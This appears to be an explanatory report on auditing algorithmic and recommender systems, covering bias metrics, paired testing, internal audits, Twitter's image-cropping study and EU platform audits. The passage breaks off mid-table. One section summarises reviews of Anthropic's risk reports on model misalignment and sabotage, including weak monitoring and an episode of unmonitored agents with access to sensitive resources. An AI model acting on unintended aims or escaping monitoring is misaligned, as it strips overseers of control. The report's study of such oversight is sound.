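# Auditing algorithmic decision systems and recommender systems: auditors, access and explanations

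## What an algorithm audit is and how bias is measured

An algorithm audit is a structured test of a software system against stated criteria that produces a finding someone can act on. Some audited systems decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a visit from a welfare investigator. Others are recommender systems, which select and order items for each user, such as posts, videos, jobs or advertisements. Auditors most often look for bias, meaning that a system treats one group of people worse than another, but they also test whether a product works and whether it complies with the law. Regulators, journalists, academics and consultancies conduct audits, as do companies on their own systems. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 that reported or discussed audits, and concluded that only some audits led to the accountability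 the auditors wanted.

### The parts of an audit

In an algorithm audit, an auditor tests a system that belongs to a company or public body, called the auditee. The auditor needs a criterion for what the system should do, evidence of what it does, and a finding that compares the two. The audit should then have consequences for the auditee. The standards body ISO defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. The EU's railway agency, ERA, reproduces this wording in its glossary entry *Audit*.

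An auditor can count as "independent" here while working for the company being audited. ISO requires only that auditors are not responsible for the thing they audit, and Birhane and colleagues likewise accept a team inside the same company if it is separate from the engineers who built the system. It helps to distinguish three kinds of audit: an internal audit by the auditee's own staff, a contracted audit by a firm the auditee pays, and an independent audit by outsiders whom the auditee neither employs nor pays.

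An audit criterion has to be precise enough that a system could fail it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls for conditions that let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can get. For example, an auditor can check whether a hiring tool selects women at no less than four fifths of the rate for men, but not whether the tool is "fair" without a more specific definition. ISO's definition of audit evidence, given in ERA's *Audit evidence*, covers records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. For an algorithm, this usually means its outputs, plus whatever else the auditor's level of access allows.

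Consequences are the part that audits most often lack. American crime laboratories use programs that compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's profile and compute how strongly the two match. Before a laboratory uses such a program on real cases, it must test it and establish which range of samples gives acceptable results. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat these tests as audits. They cite two federal cases in which the tests had consequences, because the court excluded the software's output for a sample outside the laboratory's tested range. But when they compared five laboratories' audit reports with the relevant American standard, they found that all five could pass as compliant, though none restricted the use of the software because of the errors observed. A judge who hears only that the software met the standard may therefore overestimate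 what the audit established. Jin and colleagues use the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system.

A benchmark is narrower than an audit. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a set of test data with performance metrics, which researchers share to compare models. A benchmark can supply evidence for an audit, and *Audit Cards* (2025) treats it as one kind of evaluation that an auditor may run. But a benchmark alone makes no auditee accountable for the score, and it tests a model in isolation when the harm may come from the data fed into it or from the people using it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes this criticism of pre-deployment testing in general. An audit can have the same problem, since an auditor who invents the inputs may never use the system as its users do. *Context and Symmetry in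 Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes that auditors produce inputs by following users' actual practices.

An impact assessment is broader than an audit. Assessors try to anticipate a system's effects on society, often early in development, while the design can still change. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) distinguishes the two on these grounds. Lam and colleagues add that an impact assessment has an open-ended output, such as a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit must reach a determination, for example that the system passes or fails.

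Researchers disagree about what counts as an audit. Lam and colleagues would reserve the term for evaluations in which the auditor has formal access to the system, which excludes most investigations by journalists and academics. Birhane and colleagues include those investigations if they have a concrete target and aim at accountability, but exclude studies of fairness in the abstract. The broader definition is more useful here because many of the best-known findings about platforms came from people who had no formal access.

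### From paired testing to platform audits

The method behind most bias audits is older than the algorithmic systems they examine. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers worked together to gather evidence of racial discrimination. They had no civil rights statutes to enforce, so information was their main means of persuasion.

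The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) applied the idea in a national experiment in the spring of 1977. About 300 white and 300 black testers visited rental and real estate agents in 40 metropolitan areas. The organisers paired each black tester with a white tester of the same sex and of similar age, appearance, income and family size. The two went to the same agent one after the other, asked for identical housing, and filled in a standard form without comparing notes. This method is called paired testing. If everything but race is the same, a systematic difference in treatment points to race. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reported the results of 3,264 such audits.

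In the study's rental tests, agents volunteered more apartments to the white tester in 42 percent of pairs, more to the black tester in 18 percent, and the same number to both in the remaining 40 percent. Subtracting 18 from 42 gives a net difference of 24 points. The subtraction corrects for luck, which can make two visits to the same office go differently but should favour each tester about equally. On its main index of housing availability, the study estimated discrimination at 27 percent in rentals and 15 percent in sales. At the rental rate, a black renter who visits four agents meets discrimination at least once with probability 1 − 0.73⁴, or about 72 percent. HUD counts four national studies of this kind, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012.

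Live testers have a weakness, which is that no two people differ in race alone. Paper applicants can. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers and assigned white-sounding or African-American-sounding names at random. The white names got 50 percent more callbacks. In the plainer terms of NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, an applicant with a white name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with an African-American name about 15. (Vecchione and colleagues give the result as black applicants being about 50 percent less likely to hear back, which is a slip: going from one in 10 to one in 15 is a fall of a third.)

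Résumé studies have this control, but they usually measure only callbacks. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 hiring audits in which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. An audit of hiring software can miss later discrimination in the same way, because a manager may pick unevenly from an even-handed shortlist.

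*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the audit method to internet platforms. It opens with an airline booking system from the 1960s. American Airlines, which owned the system, noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen and arranged for that flight to be its own. The company's president told Congress that it had built the system for this preferential display. In 1984 the US regulator required that the ordering criteria be disclosed to anyone who asked.

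A housing study estimated how common discrimination was across a market, and the results for any single landlord mattered little. A platform audit investigates a named company, often one with most of its market. Sandvig and colleagues expected such companies to fight back and thought the work would resemble investigative reporting more than a survey. They sketched five audit designs, from reading the platform's code to recruiting people to use the platform and report what they see. They doubted that reading the code alone would reveal much, because a discriminatory result can depend on the combination of an algorithm and its data.

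### How a recommender system works

Most large recommender systems work in three steps. The first uses a fast, crude method to gather candidates, because a platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely for each visit. A common technique represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and fetches the items whose numbers are close to the user's. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this step favours recall over precision, which means accepting some irrelevant items to avoid missing good ones.

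In the second step, a model that needs more computation predicts how the user would react to each candidate, for example the probability of a click, a reply or a long viewing time. In the third step, the system combines these predictions into one score per item, orders the items by score, and then typically adjusts the list for other aims. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization among these aims.

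The social network X, formerly Twitter, is unusually open about how its feed works. PPC Land (2026) reported that the company released the source code for its main feed on 20 January 2026. According to the description X published with the code, the feed draws on posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. One model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with each post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions.

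Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts even when nothing about the user or the posts has changed. In an invented example, a user has a 10 percent chance of liking post A and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, and a 4 percent chance of liking post B and a 3 percent chance of replying to it. If a like and a reply count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B comes first.

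An auditor who sees only the finished feed cannot tell which step produced a pattern. A job advertisement may be missing from women's feeds because it never became a candidate, because the model predicted that women would not click, or because a later adjustment pushed it down. Some systems also combine these steps in one model. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a model at the streaming service Yandex Music that replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking stages after them.

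By contrast, a fixed yes/no classifier, such as a tool that accepts or rejects job applications, gives the same answer to the same input. An auditor can submit 1,000 applications, count the acceptances in each group, and repeat the test a week later to check the result.

This procedure works poorly on a personalized feed. The feed depends on the user's past behaviour, so two people who differ in gender also differ in thousands of past clicks. If their feeds differ, the cause may be gender, their own behaviour, or behaviour that earlier recommendations encouraged. Sandvig and colleagues also point out that a platform may never generate the same page twice. One person's bad recommendation is therefore weak evidence. The auditor needs to show that it recurs across many users, in a sample that includes the groups of interest.

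The systems being audited also change. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, single out the short life of algorithmically curated content as an obstacle to studying it. The operator may also alter the algorithm. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite research on Facebook and polarization in 2020, during which the algorithm under study changed without notice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion about a general-purpose AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state explicitly the conditions under which they apply and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

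### Measuring bias

To measure bias, an auditor picks a favourable outcome and compares that outcome across groups. For a hiring tool, the outcome is selection. For a recommender system, it might be that the user sees a given job vacancy, which lets the auditor treat a feed as a series of yes/no outcomes.

Take a tool that selects 100 of 500 men and 70 of 500 women. The selection rates are 20 percent and 14 percent. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, here 6 percentage points. Godinot and colleagues write it as

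gap = P(selected | group 1) − P(selected | group 0),

where each term is the probability of selection for a member of that group. The auditor estimates both from a sample and flags the system if the gap, in either direction, exceeds a tolerance set beforehand. With a tolerance of 5 points this tool fails.

The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by that of the most favoured group, which for the tool is 14 / 20 = 0.70. The four-fifths rule, a widely used rule of thumb, flags any ratio below 0.8. Selecting ten more women would have brought the tool's ratio to exactly 0.80, so in a sample of this size, sampling error could determine whether the tool is flagged. In the résumé experiment, one callback in 15 against one in 10 gives a ratio of about 0.67. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, chose the impact ratio for a fairness dashboard partly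 because people in personnel departments already know it.

The gap and the ratio are calculated from the same two selection rates but can lead to different conclusions. If the tool had selected 450 men and 420 women, the gap would still be 6 points, but the ratio would be 0.93, which is close to parity. A fixed minimum ratio therefore allows a smaller gap when selection is rare than when it is common. Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard instead compares each group with the average of all applicants. In the original example that average is 17 percent, so the dashboard would show women 3 points below it.

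Neither measure takes account of who was qualified. Error-rate gaps do. The auditor asks what share of qualified people the tool selects in each group (the true positive rate) and what share of unqualified people it selects by mistake (the false positive rate). Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the usual name for equality on both counts, equalized odds. Suppose the 1,000 applicants look like this:

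| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 300 | 180 |
| Qualified and selected | 90 (30%) | 54 (30%) |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 of 200 (5%) | 16 of 320 (5%) |
| Selected in total | 100 | 70 |

The error rates match, and the impact ratio is still 0.70. Now suppose that 200 people in each group were qualified, and that the tool picked 90 of the qualified men and 60 of the qualified women, plus 10 unqualified people from each group. The totals are again 100 and 70, so selection rates alone can't distinguish this case from the previous one, even though a qualified man now has a 45 percent chance of being picked and a qualified woman has a 30 percent chance.

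This is also why the measures conflict. A group's selection rate equals its true positive rate times the share of its members who are qualified, plus its false positive rate times the share who are not. If the groups have different shares of qualified members and the tool is better than chance, groups with equal error rates must have unequal selection rates. In the table, selecting 30 more women would close the demographic parity gap. But even if all 30 were qualified, the tool would then select 47 percent of qualified women and 30 percent of qualified men. A further measure, the share of selected people who are qualified, gives a different result from both. In the table, it is 90 percent for men and 77 percent for women.

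Calculation alone can't determine which bias metric to use. Verheyden and colleagues note that researchers have proposed more than fifty, many of them incompatible with each other, and they regard the choice as a value judgement that data scientists usually make for everyone else. In their experiment, most of the 70 personnel staff and job seekers could identify the most disadvantaged group from a dashboard, but the median score on a test of how the metrics worked was 43 percent.

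Measuring error rates also requires ground truth, an independent record of the right answers, which auditors often lack. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* observes that researchers then check for parity between groups instead. Even when a record exists, it may be biased. If past managers rated women's work unfairly and those ratings determine who counts as "qualified", a tool will repeat the unfairness even if its error rates are equal for women and men.

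The counterfactual test examines individuals rather than groups. The auditor takes an application, changes only the gender, say from female to male, and checks whether the decision changes. Repeating this for every applicant gives the share whose outcome would change. The résumé experiment used the same method, which holds other characteristics constant in a way that housing tests with human testers cannot.

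A test that changes only an applicant's recorded gender and checks whether the decision flips can miss bias that works through proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected trait, as a postcode can about ethnicity. A tool that never reads the gender field will pass with no flips, even if it penalises career breaks and so rejects more women. The auditor can change the career break too, but must then decide which differences between men and women are part of gender and which are legitimate reasons to prefer one applicant. Reasonable people disagree about that, and the test cannot resolve the disagreement.

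### Kinds of explanation

A group comparison can also miss biases that cancel out. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, leaving the selection rates equal. To notice this, the auditor needs some explanation of how the system reached its outputs. Such explanations take several forms, and experiments are needed to test whether they help auditors in practice.

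A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. For example, it might start from an average score of 55, add 12 for work experience and subtract 9 for a gap in employment, giving 58. Ferrara's method uses Shapley values to compare such attributions between groups. Shapley values are a technique from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the applicant would have scored 61 and made the shortlist with an employment gap of four months instead of ten. The search for this change starts from the result, whereas the counterfactual test above starts from a trait the auditor has chosen.

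Some systems' decisions can be explained by a rule or decision path, the sequence of conditions that led to the answer. For example, a system might reject a job applicant after finding, in order, less than five years' experience, an employment gap of over six months and no professional certificate. A reader can follow every step and could apply the same rule to the next applicant by hand.

The explanation ordinary users see most often is a short label beside a recommendation, such as "Suggested because you watched gardening videos". The platform writes this label, which may identify a real influence on the ranking but may also leave out stronger ones.

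## Audits that companies carry out on themselves

A platform can audit its own recommender system. Its staff can read the code, query the model as often as they like and test a change before any user sees it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), all but one of whom worked at Google, set out the best-known procedure for such internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They wanted a company's internal auditors to check before launch whether a product meets the company's declared ethical principles, and they accepted that the company might have to abandon the product as a result. They chose the company's own principles as the standard because the field had not agreed on one.

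### Five stages, from scoping to reflection

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team's requirements document and the company's declared principles | The auditors' ethical review of the intended use, and their social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Existing development records, and interviews with engineers and managers | A map of the people and systems involved, interview findings, and a first draft of the failure table |
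| Collecting documents | The product team's descriptions of its data and models | The auditors' checklist of what exists and what is missing |
| Testing | The system, the documents and the failure table | Test results and a chart that ranks the risks, both from the auditors |
| Reflection | The test results and the declared principles | A repair plan from auditors and engineers together, a file of the project's history, and the auditors' summary report |

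Raji and colleagues follow two invented clients of a software consultancy through these stages. One wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile.

During scoping, the auditors ask whom the system could affect and look at how similar products have fared elsewhere, but they barely examine the system itself. For the screening tool, they would record that a missed case can leave a child in danger and that a false alarm can break up a family. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalized groups to take part in this review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

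During mapping, the auditors establish who built which part, and why. A choice that makes sense to one engineer can cause trouble when combined with another team's choice. Some choices of technical metric also involve a hidden value judgement, such as whether the screening tool should tolerate more false alarms to miss fewer cases. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each.

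The auditors then gather the documents. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and a datasheet describes how a team collected its data and whom the data cover. The datasheet for the smile detector would show that about 78 percent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or require the product team to do so.

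During the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. They might give the screening tool a range of family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. During the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles. The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and have the booth ask permission before using the feature. It might cancel the screening tool.

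The procedure assigns an author to most of these documents but requires no signatures. Managers can review the repair plan before launch, but nobody has to sign a statement accepting a known fault. A company that wants to trace such a decision later has to add that step itself.

### One row of a failure table

Suppose the auditors of a social feed suspect that it ranks posts in a minority language too low. They write 1,000 pairs of posts with the same content in the majority and minority languages, and enter them as candidates for test accounts that read both languages equally. The majority version reaches the top 20 places in 400 cases and the minority version in 220. The impact ratio is 220 / 400 = 0.55. The row in the failure table might read:

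| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Minority-language posts rank below equivalent majority-language posts |
| Likely cause | The model that predicts replies has seen few examples in the language and predicts too little engagement |
| Effect | Writers lose their audience, and readers miss local news |
| Principle at risk | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Likelihood | High: the gap appears on nearly every topic tested |
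| Severity | Medium |
| Priority | High |
| Action | Add training examples, correct the predictions for each language, repeat the 1,000 pairs |
| Responsible | Head of ranking |

Raji and colleagues take the likelihood of a failure from the tests, and its severity from the impact assessment and interviews. They put failures that are both likely and dangerous first but give no formula for ranking the rest, so people could disagree about where this row belongs. The ranking team might call the severity low because few users speak the language, and the row would move down the list. Auditors with the same test results would call it high if they had interviewed speakers and learned that they rely on the feed for flood warnings.

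There is also no agreed pass mark. Suppose retraining raises the minority figure from 220 to 300, for a ratio of 0.75. The feed still fails the four-fifths rule but would pass a company standard of 0.7. Raji and colleagues leave open how close to parity is close enough, but suggest that the field could develop tolerable-risk thresholds like those in safety engineering. Without an agreed threshold, a company can choose its pass mark after seeing the result.

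### Why outsiders discount a clean report

The case against relying on self-audits is that the auditors answer to the company that built the system. Internal auditors see more of a system than other testers do, but the company decides what they examine, owns what they find and chooses whether to publish it. An outsider who reads a clean report therefore can't tell whether the system is sound or whether the auditors missed, avoided or softened a fault.

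Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders usually get only a finished system's outputs, while staff can examine training data and earlier versions of a model. Twitter's audit of its image cropping illustrates what this access adds. In September 2020, users posted photos of two people in which Twitter's automatic preview had kept the lighter-skinned person and cropped out the darker-skinned one. One user ran 92 trials, too few to settle whether the pattern was general.

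Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, then tested the company's model as Twitter employees. The model scored each point in a photo for how likely people were to look at it, and the software cropped around the highest score. The team joined randomly chosen photos of two celebrities from different groups side by side, repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, and recorded whose photo contained the highest-scoring point. If the model treated two groups equally, that point would fall on each group half the time. When white women were paired with Black men, it fell on the woman in 63.5 percent of cases, with a margin of error of one percentage point, which gives an impact ratio of 36.5 / 63.5, or 0.57.

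Yee and colleagues also used their access to the scores to look for a cause. They scored each photo alone and compared the scores afterwards, which someone who saw only finished previews could not have done. This reversed the preference for white men over Black men, so the rest of the picture was evidently affecting the result. They suspected that lighter skin stood out more against the dark backgrounds common in their photos, but called this explanation speculative.

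However, users were the first to notice the problem. Internal auditors may see most of the system but know less than its users about what goes wrong in practice.

It is harder to dispute that internal auditors answer to the company they audit. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with that company. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for internal audit but accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence it. The company also decides whether to keep the auditors. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed nearly all of the machine-learning ethics team behind the cropping study. The layoffs covered about half of Twitter's staff, so they are poor evidence of retaliation for any particular finding, but they show that a new owner can end an internal audit programme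 within days.

The company chooses which systems to audit before the procedure begins. Raji and colleagues leave this choice outside their framework and describe it as discretionary. The auditors also report mainly to people inside the company, and the framework's five stages do not include publication.

Facebook's internal research became public only because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of documents and gave them to US regulators, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began reporting on them in September 2021. In one survey, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook objected that the coverage was selective. On every problem in the survey except body image, 11 of the 12, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said that Instagram helped than said it made things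 worse. The research was not strictly an audit, since it had no standard that Instagram could fail, but it shows why publication matters. Facebook's objection was reasonable, but outsiders could not have checked it earlier because Facebook had kept the study private.

Twitter published an unfavourable result about its own photo-cropping software. Yee and colleagues recommended that the company stop cropping by predicted attention, partly because no fairness metric measures a user's loss of control over how a photo appears. Twitter began showing standard photos in full in its phone apps the same month. Later in 2021 it published a study of how its feed amplified political content. A company has little reason to invent a bias in its own software, so its admission of one is stronger evidence than a report that found no bias would be.

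How much a clean report is worth depends on which of its powers over the audit a company uses. In an invented example, 50 of 100 systems have a serious fault, and an audit catches 80 percent of the faulty systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. Ten faulty systems and 45 sound ones then get clean reports, so a system with a clean report has a 10 / 55, or 18 percent, chance of being faulty. If companies suppress every bad report, that figure stays the same, because the same systems still get clean reports, but the absence of a report becomes a warning sign.

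A company's control over the scope of its audits does more damage. Suppose each company runs three audits with different scopes and publishes a clean one. If the three results are independent, a faulty system gets at least one clean result with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, and a sound system almost always does. The chance that a system with a published clean report is faulty rises from 18 to 33 percent. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many audits the company ran.

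### Changing whom the auditors answer to

Schuett proposes that internal auditors report to the board of directors instead of management. He writes about companies that develop the most capable AI models, and he uses "internal audit" more narrowly than Raji and colleagues do. His auditors examine how well the company manages its risks, and may never test a model themselves.

His proposal follows the Three Lines Model, which is common in banks and listed companies. The first line builds the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line advises and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and takes no part in running the business. At a social platform, the ranking team might test the feed for language bias, a risk team might question the test, and internal audit might tell the board that neither team had interviewed any speakers of the affected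 languages.

Schuett argues that the board needs internal audit because its outside members work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells them how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that account. Internal audit could also take reports from employees who fear retaliation from their managers, which would give someone in Haugen's position a route to the board. Schuett notes that taking such reports is not a typical role for internal auditors.

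Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit at other companies with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. He had no comparable evidence from AI developers, since none of the leading ones appeared to have an internal audit function when he wrote. He also expects a shortage of people who understand both auditing and AI. Even a well-informed board may lose a dispute with management. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because members felt that he had withheld information, and some of them then had to resign. Schuett cautions that it is hard to say what internal audit would have changed.

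The board is also part of the company being audited, so better reports to the directors may well make the product safer, but they give the public nothing to check. The US government goes further. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), each federal agency has an inspector general who audits it from within, while a separate body, the Government Accountability Office, sets standards for internal audit across the government and investigates how agencies spend public money. Companies have no equivalent unless the law creates one. Schuett would not rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily. He thinks the most advanced AI developers will eventually need regulation, which may include a requirement to have an internal audit function.

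### Fixed duties to publish

Requiring companies to publish their audits would address the outsiders' problem more directly. A company would have to announce the scope and the pass mark before testing, then publish the result, good or bad, by a set date. In the invented example, requiring companies to commit to one audit would lower the chance that a system with a clean report has a fault from 33 back to 18 percent. A rule that covered only finished reports would achieve less, because a company could stop an audit that was going badly.

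Publishing audits can also make them less thorough, because staff who expect every finding to reach the newspapers have a reason to test gently or avoid awkward questions. Much of an internal audit's value comes from asking those questions. A duty to publish therefore works best when it also sets the minimum that the audit must cover. Even then, readers have to trust the company's account of its own tests unless someone else can examine them.

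### Outside review of the internal report

The AI developer Anthropic has itself assessed whether its Claude models could contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic published their report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) even includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

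*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the part of the August assessment that concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

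That last doubt matters most for a self-assessment. If the audit in the invented example caught only 20 percent of faulty systems instead of 80, then 40 faulty and 45 sound systems would get clean reports. The chance of a fault behind a clean report would be 47 percent, barely below the 50 percent that readers assumed before the audit. A company can therefore be right that its system is sound, even if its audit would probably have cleared a faulty system too.

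Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report still contained awkward episodes, several of which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

The review was itself limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before the company arranged for embedded evaluators. They could find weak reasoning in the report but had little chance of finding facts missing from it. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

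METR got much more internal data for its next reviews, which covered the risk that AI systems take over AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. There may be good reasons for such an update, but anyone comparing successive reports has to check whether a different result comes from a change in the models or in the threshold.

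Greater access came with more redaction in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know how much of the conclusion they are taking on trust. Companies could disclose the same information about redactions in their own reports.

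Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside review can do much more until companies make testable claims. Cotra argues that developers do not yet state their safety claims in a standard form that an outsider could verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would undermine human control. Twitter's cropping study addressed an easier question. Yee and colleagues released their code and explained how to rebuild their set of photos, so anyone who doubts the 63.5 percent figure can run the comparison again without asking the company.

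## Hired outside auditors and the EU's platform audits

Few company tests are as easy to repeat as Twitter's, so outsiders usually need someone who can check inside the company. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to have an outside firm audit them at least once a year. Under the Act, these are "independent" audits, but the platform chooses and pays the firm, so this report treats them as contracted audits.

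### The terms of the yearly audit

The duty covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Size is the only test, as Rijo explains in *Explaining VLOP* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, keeps the list of these services and enforces the Act against the companies on it. It added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). A newly listed service has four months before its first audit period begins and up to a year after that to obtain the report, so the first audits of these three are due around the end of 2027.

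Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the conditions that Article 37 sets for the auditor. The firm must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. It requires the platform itself to check that a firm meets these conditions before hiring it. It also allows the firm that audits a company's accounts to audit its platform, so an auditor may have a second fee from the same client that it could lose.

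The auditor has strong rights on paper. The platform must hand over all the data needed for the audit, open its premises and testing environments, make staff available and explain how its algorithms interact. The auditor chooses methods and samples without the platform's influence. Academic researchers have a narrower right to platform data.

The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence, from evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reliable. To plan the work, the auditor estimates three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a service of this kind breaks the rule, control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss the problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it. Financial auditors conventionally multiply the three. If these risks were 50, 40 and 25 percent, for example, the chance of an unnoticed breach would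 be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 percent. If the auditor never tested the algorithm that the rule concerns, detection risk would approach 100 percent and the total would approach 20 percent. Yet the rules require auditors to test algorithms only where they have "reasonable doubts" or judge a test necessary.

For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance either way must explain why in the report. When an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the platform has one month to adopt a plan to carry them out. It may reject a measure, but must explain why and describe any alternative steps. A negative opinion brings no automatic penalty, because the Commission bases its fines on its own findings.

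### Techniques from financial auditing

The first-round auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's five techniques for gathering evidence. To see how these work on a recommender system, suppose a platform limits its feed to three dieting videos in any twenty, and its engineers check weekly that the limit holds.

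| Technique | What the auditor does | Applied to the dieting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reads records, policies, settings or code | Finds the limit of three in the settings |
| Observation | Watches staff carry out a procedure | Watches an engineer run the weekly check |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Asks the head of ranking what happens when the check fails |
| Confirmation | Obtains corroboration from a third party | Asks the contractor that labels videos by topic how it labels them |
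| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure independently | Runs the weekly check again on the same records |

The platform could pass on all five counts while a teenager sees one dieting video after another, because the contractor's labels miss dieting videos that never mention a diet. Re-performance comes closest to an experiment, but here it repeats the platform's check with the same labels.

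Solarova and colleagues trace the weakness to the techniques' origin. The techniques establish that a control exists and works at the time of the audit. This is sensible for a ledger, which stays the same unless someone changes it, but a recommender system keeps learning from new data while its operator runs experiments on it. The Commission's rules also mention tests in simulated environments, scraping and adversarial testing, among other methods, so the law does not confine auditors to these five techniques.

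### Four reports and three duties

Solarova and colleagues read the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared at the end of 2024. The accounting firm EY wrote the first three and its competitor KPMG the fourth. For each platform, the researchers recorded how the auditors tested compliance with three duties, what evidence they cited, which limits they admitted and what they concluded. They chose duties that an auditor cannot verify from documents alone:

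- Platforms must let users change how the recommender system selects items for them, and must offer an option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or traits.
- Platforms must not show advertisements based on profiling to users whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors.
- Platforms must not let advertisers target people through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as their health, sexual orientation or political opinions.

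| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared outputs before and after changing the options, and found that the choice had an influence | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about changes to the system over the whole period |
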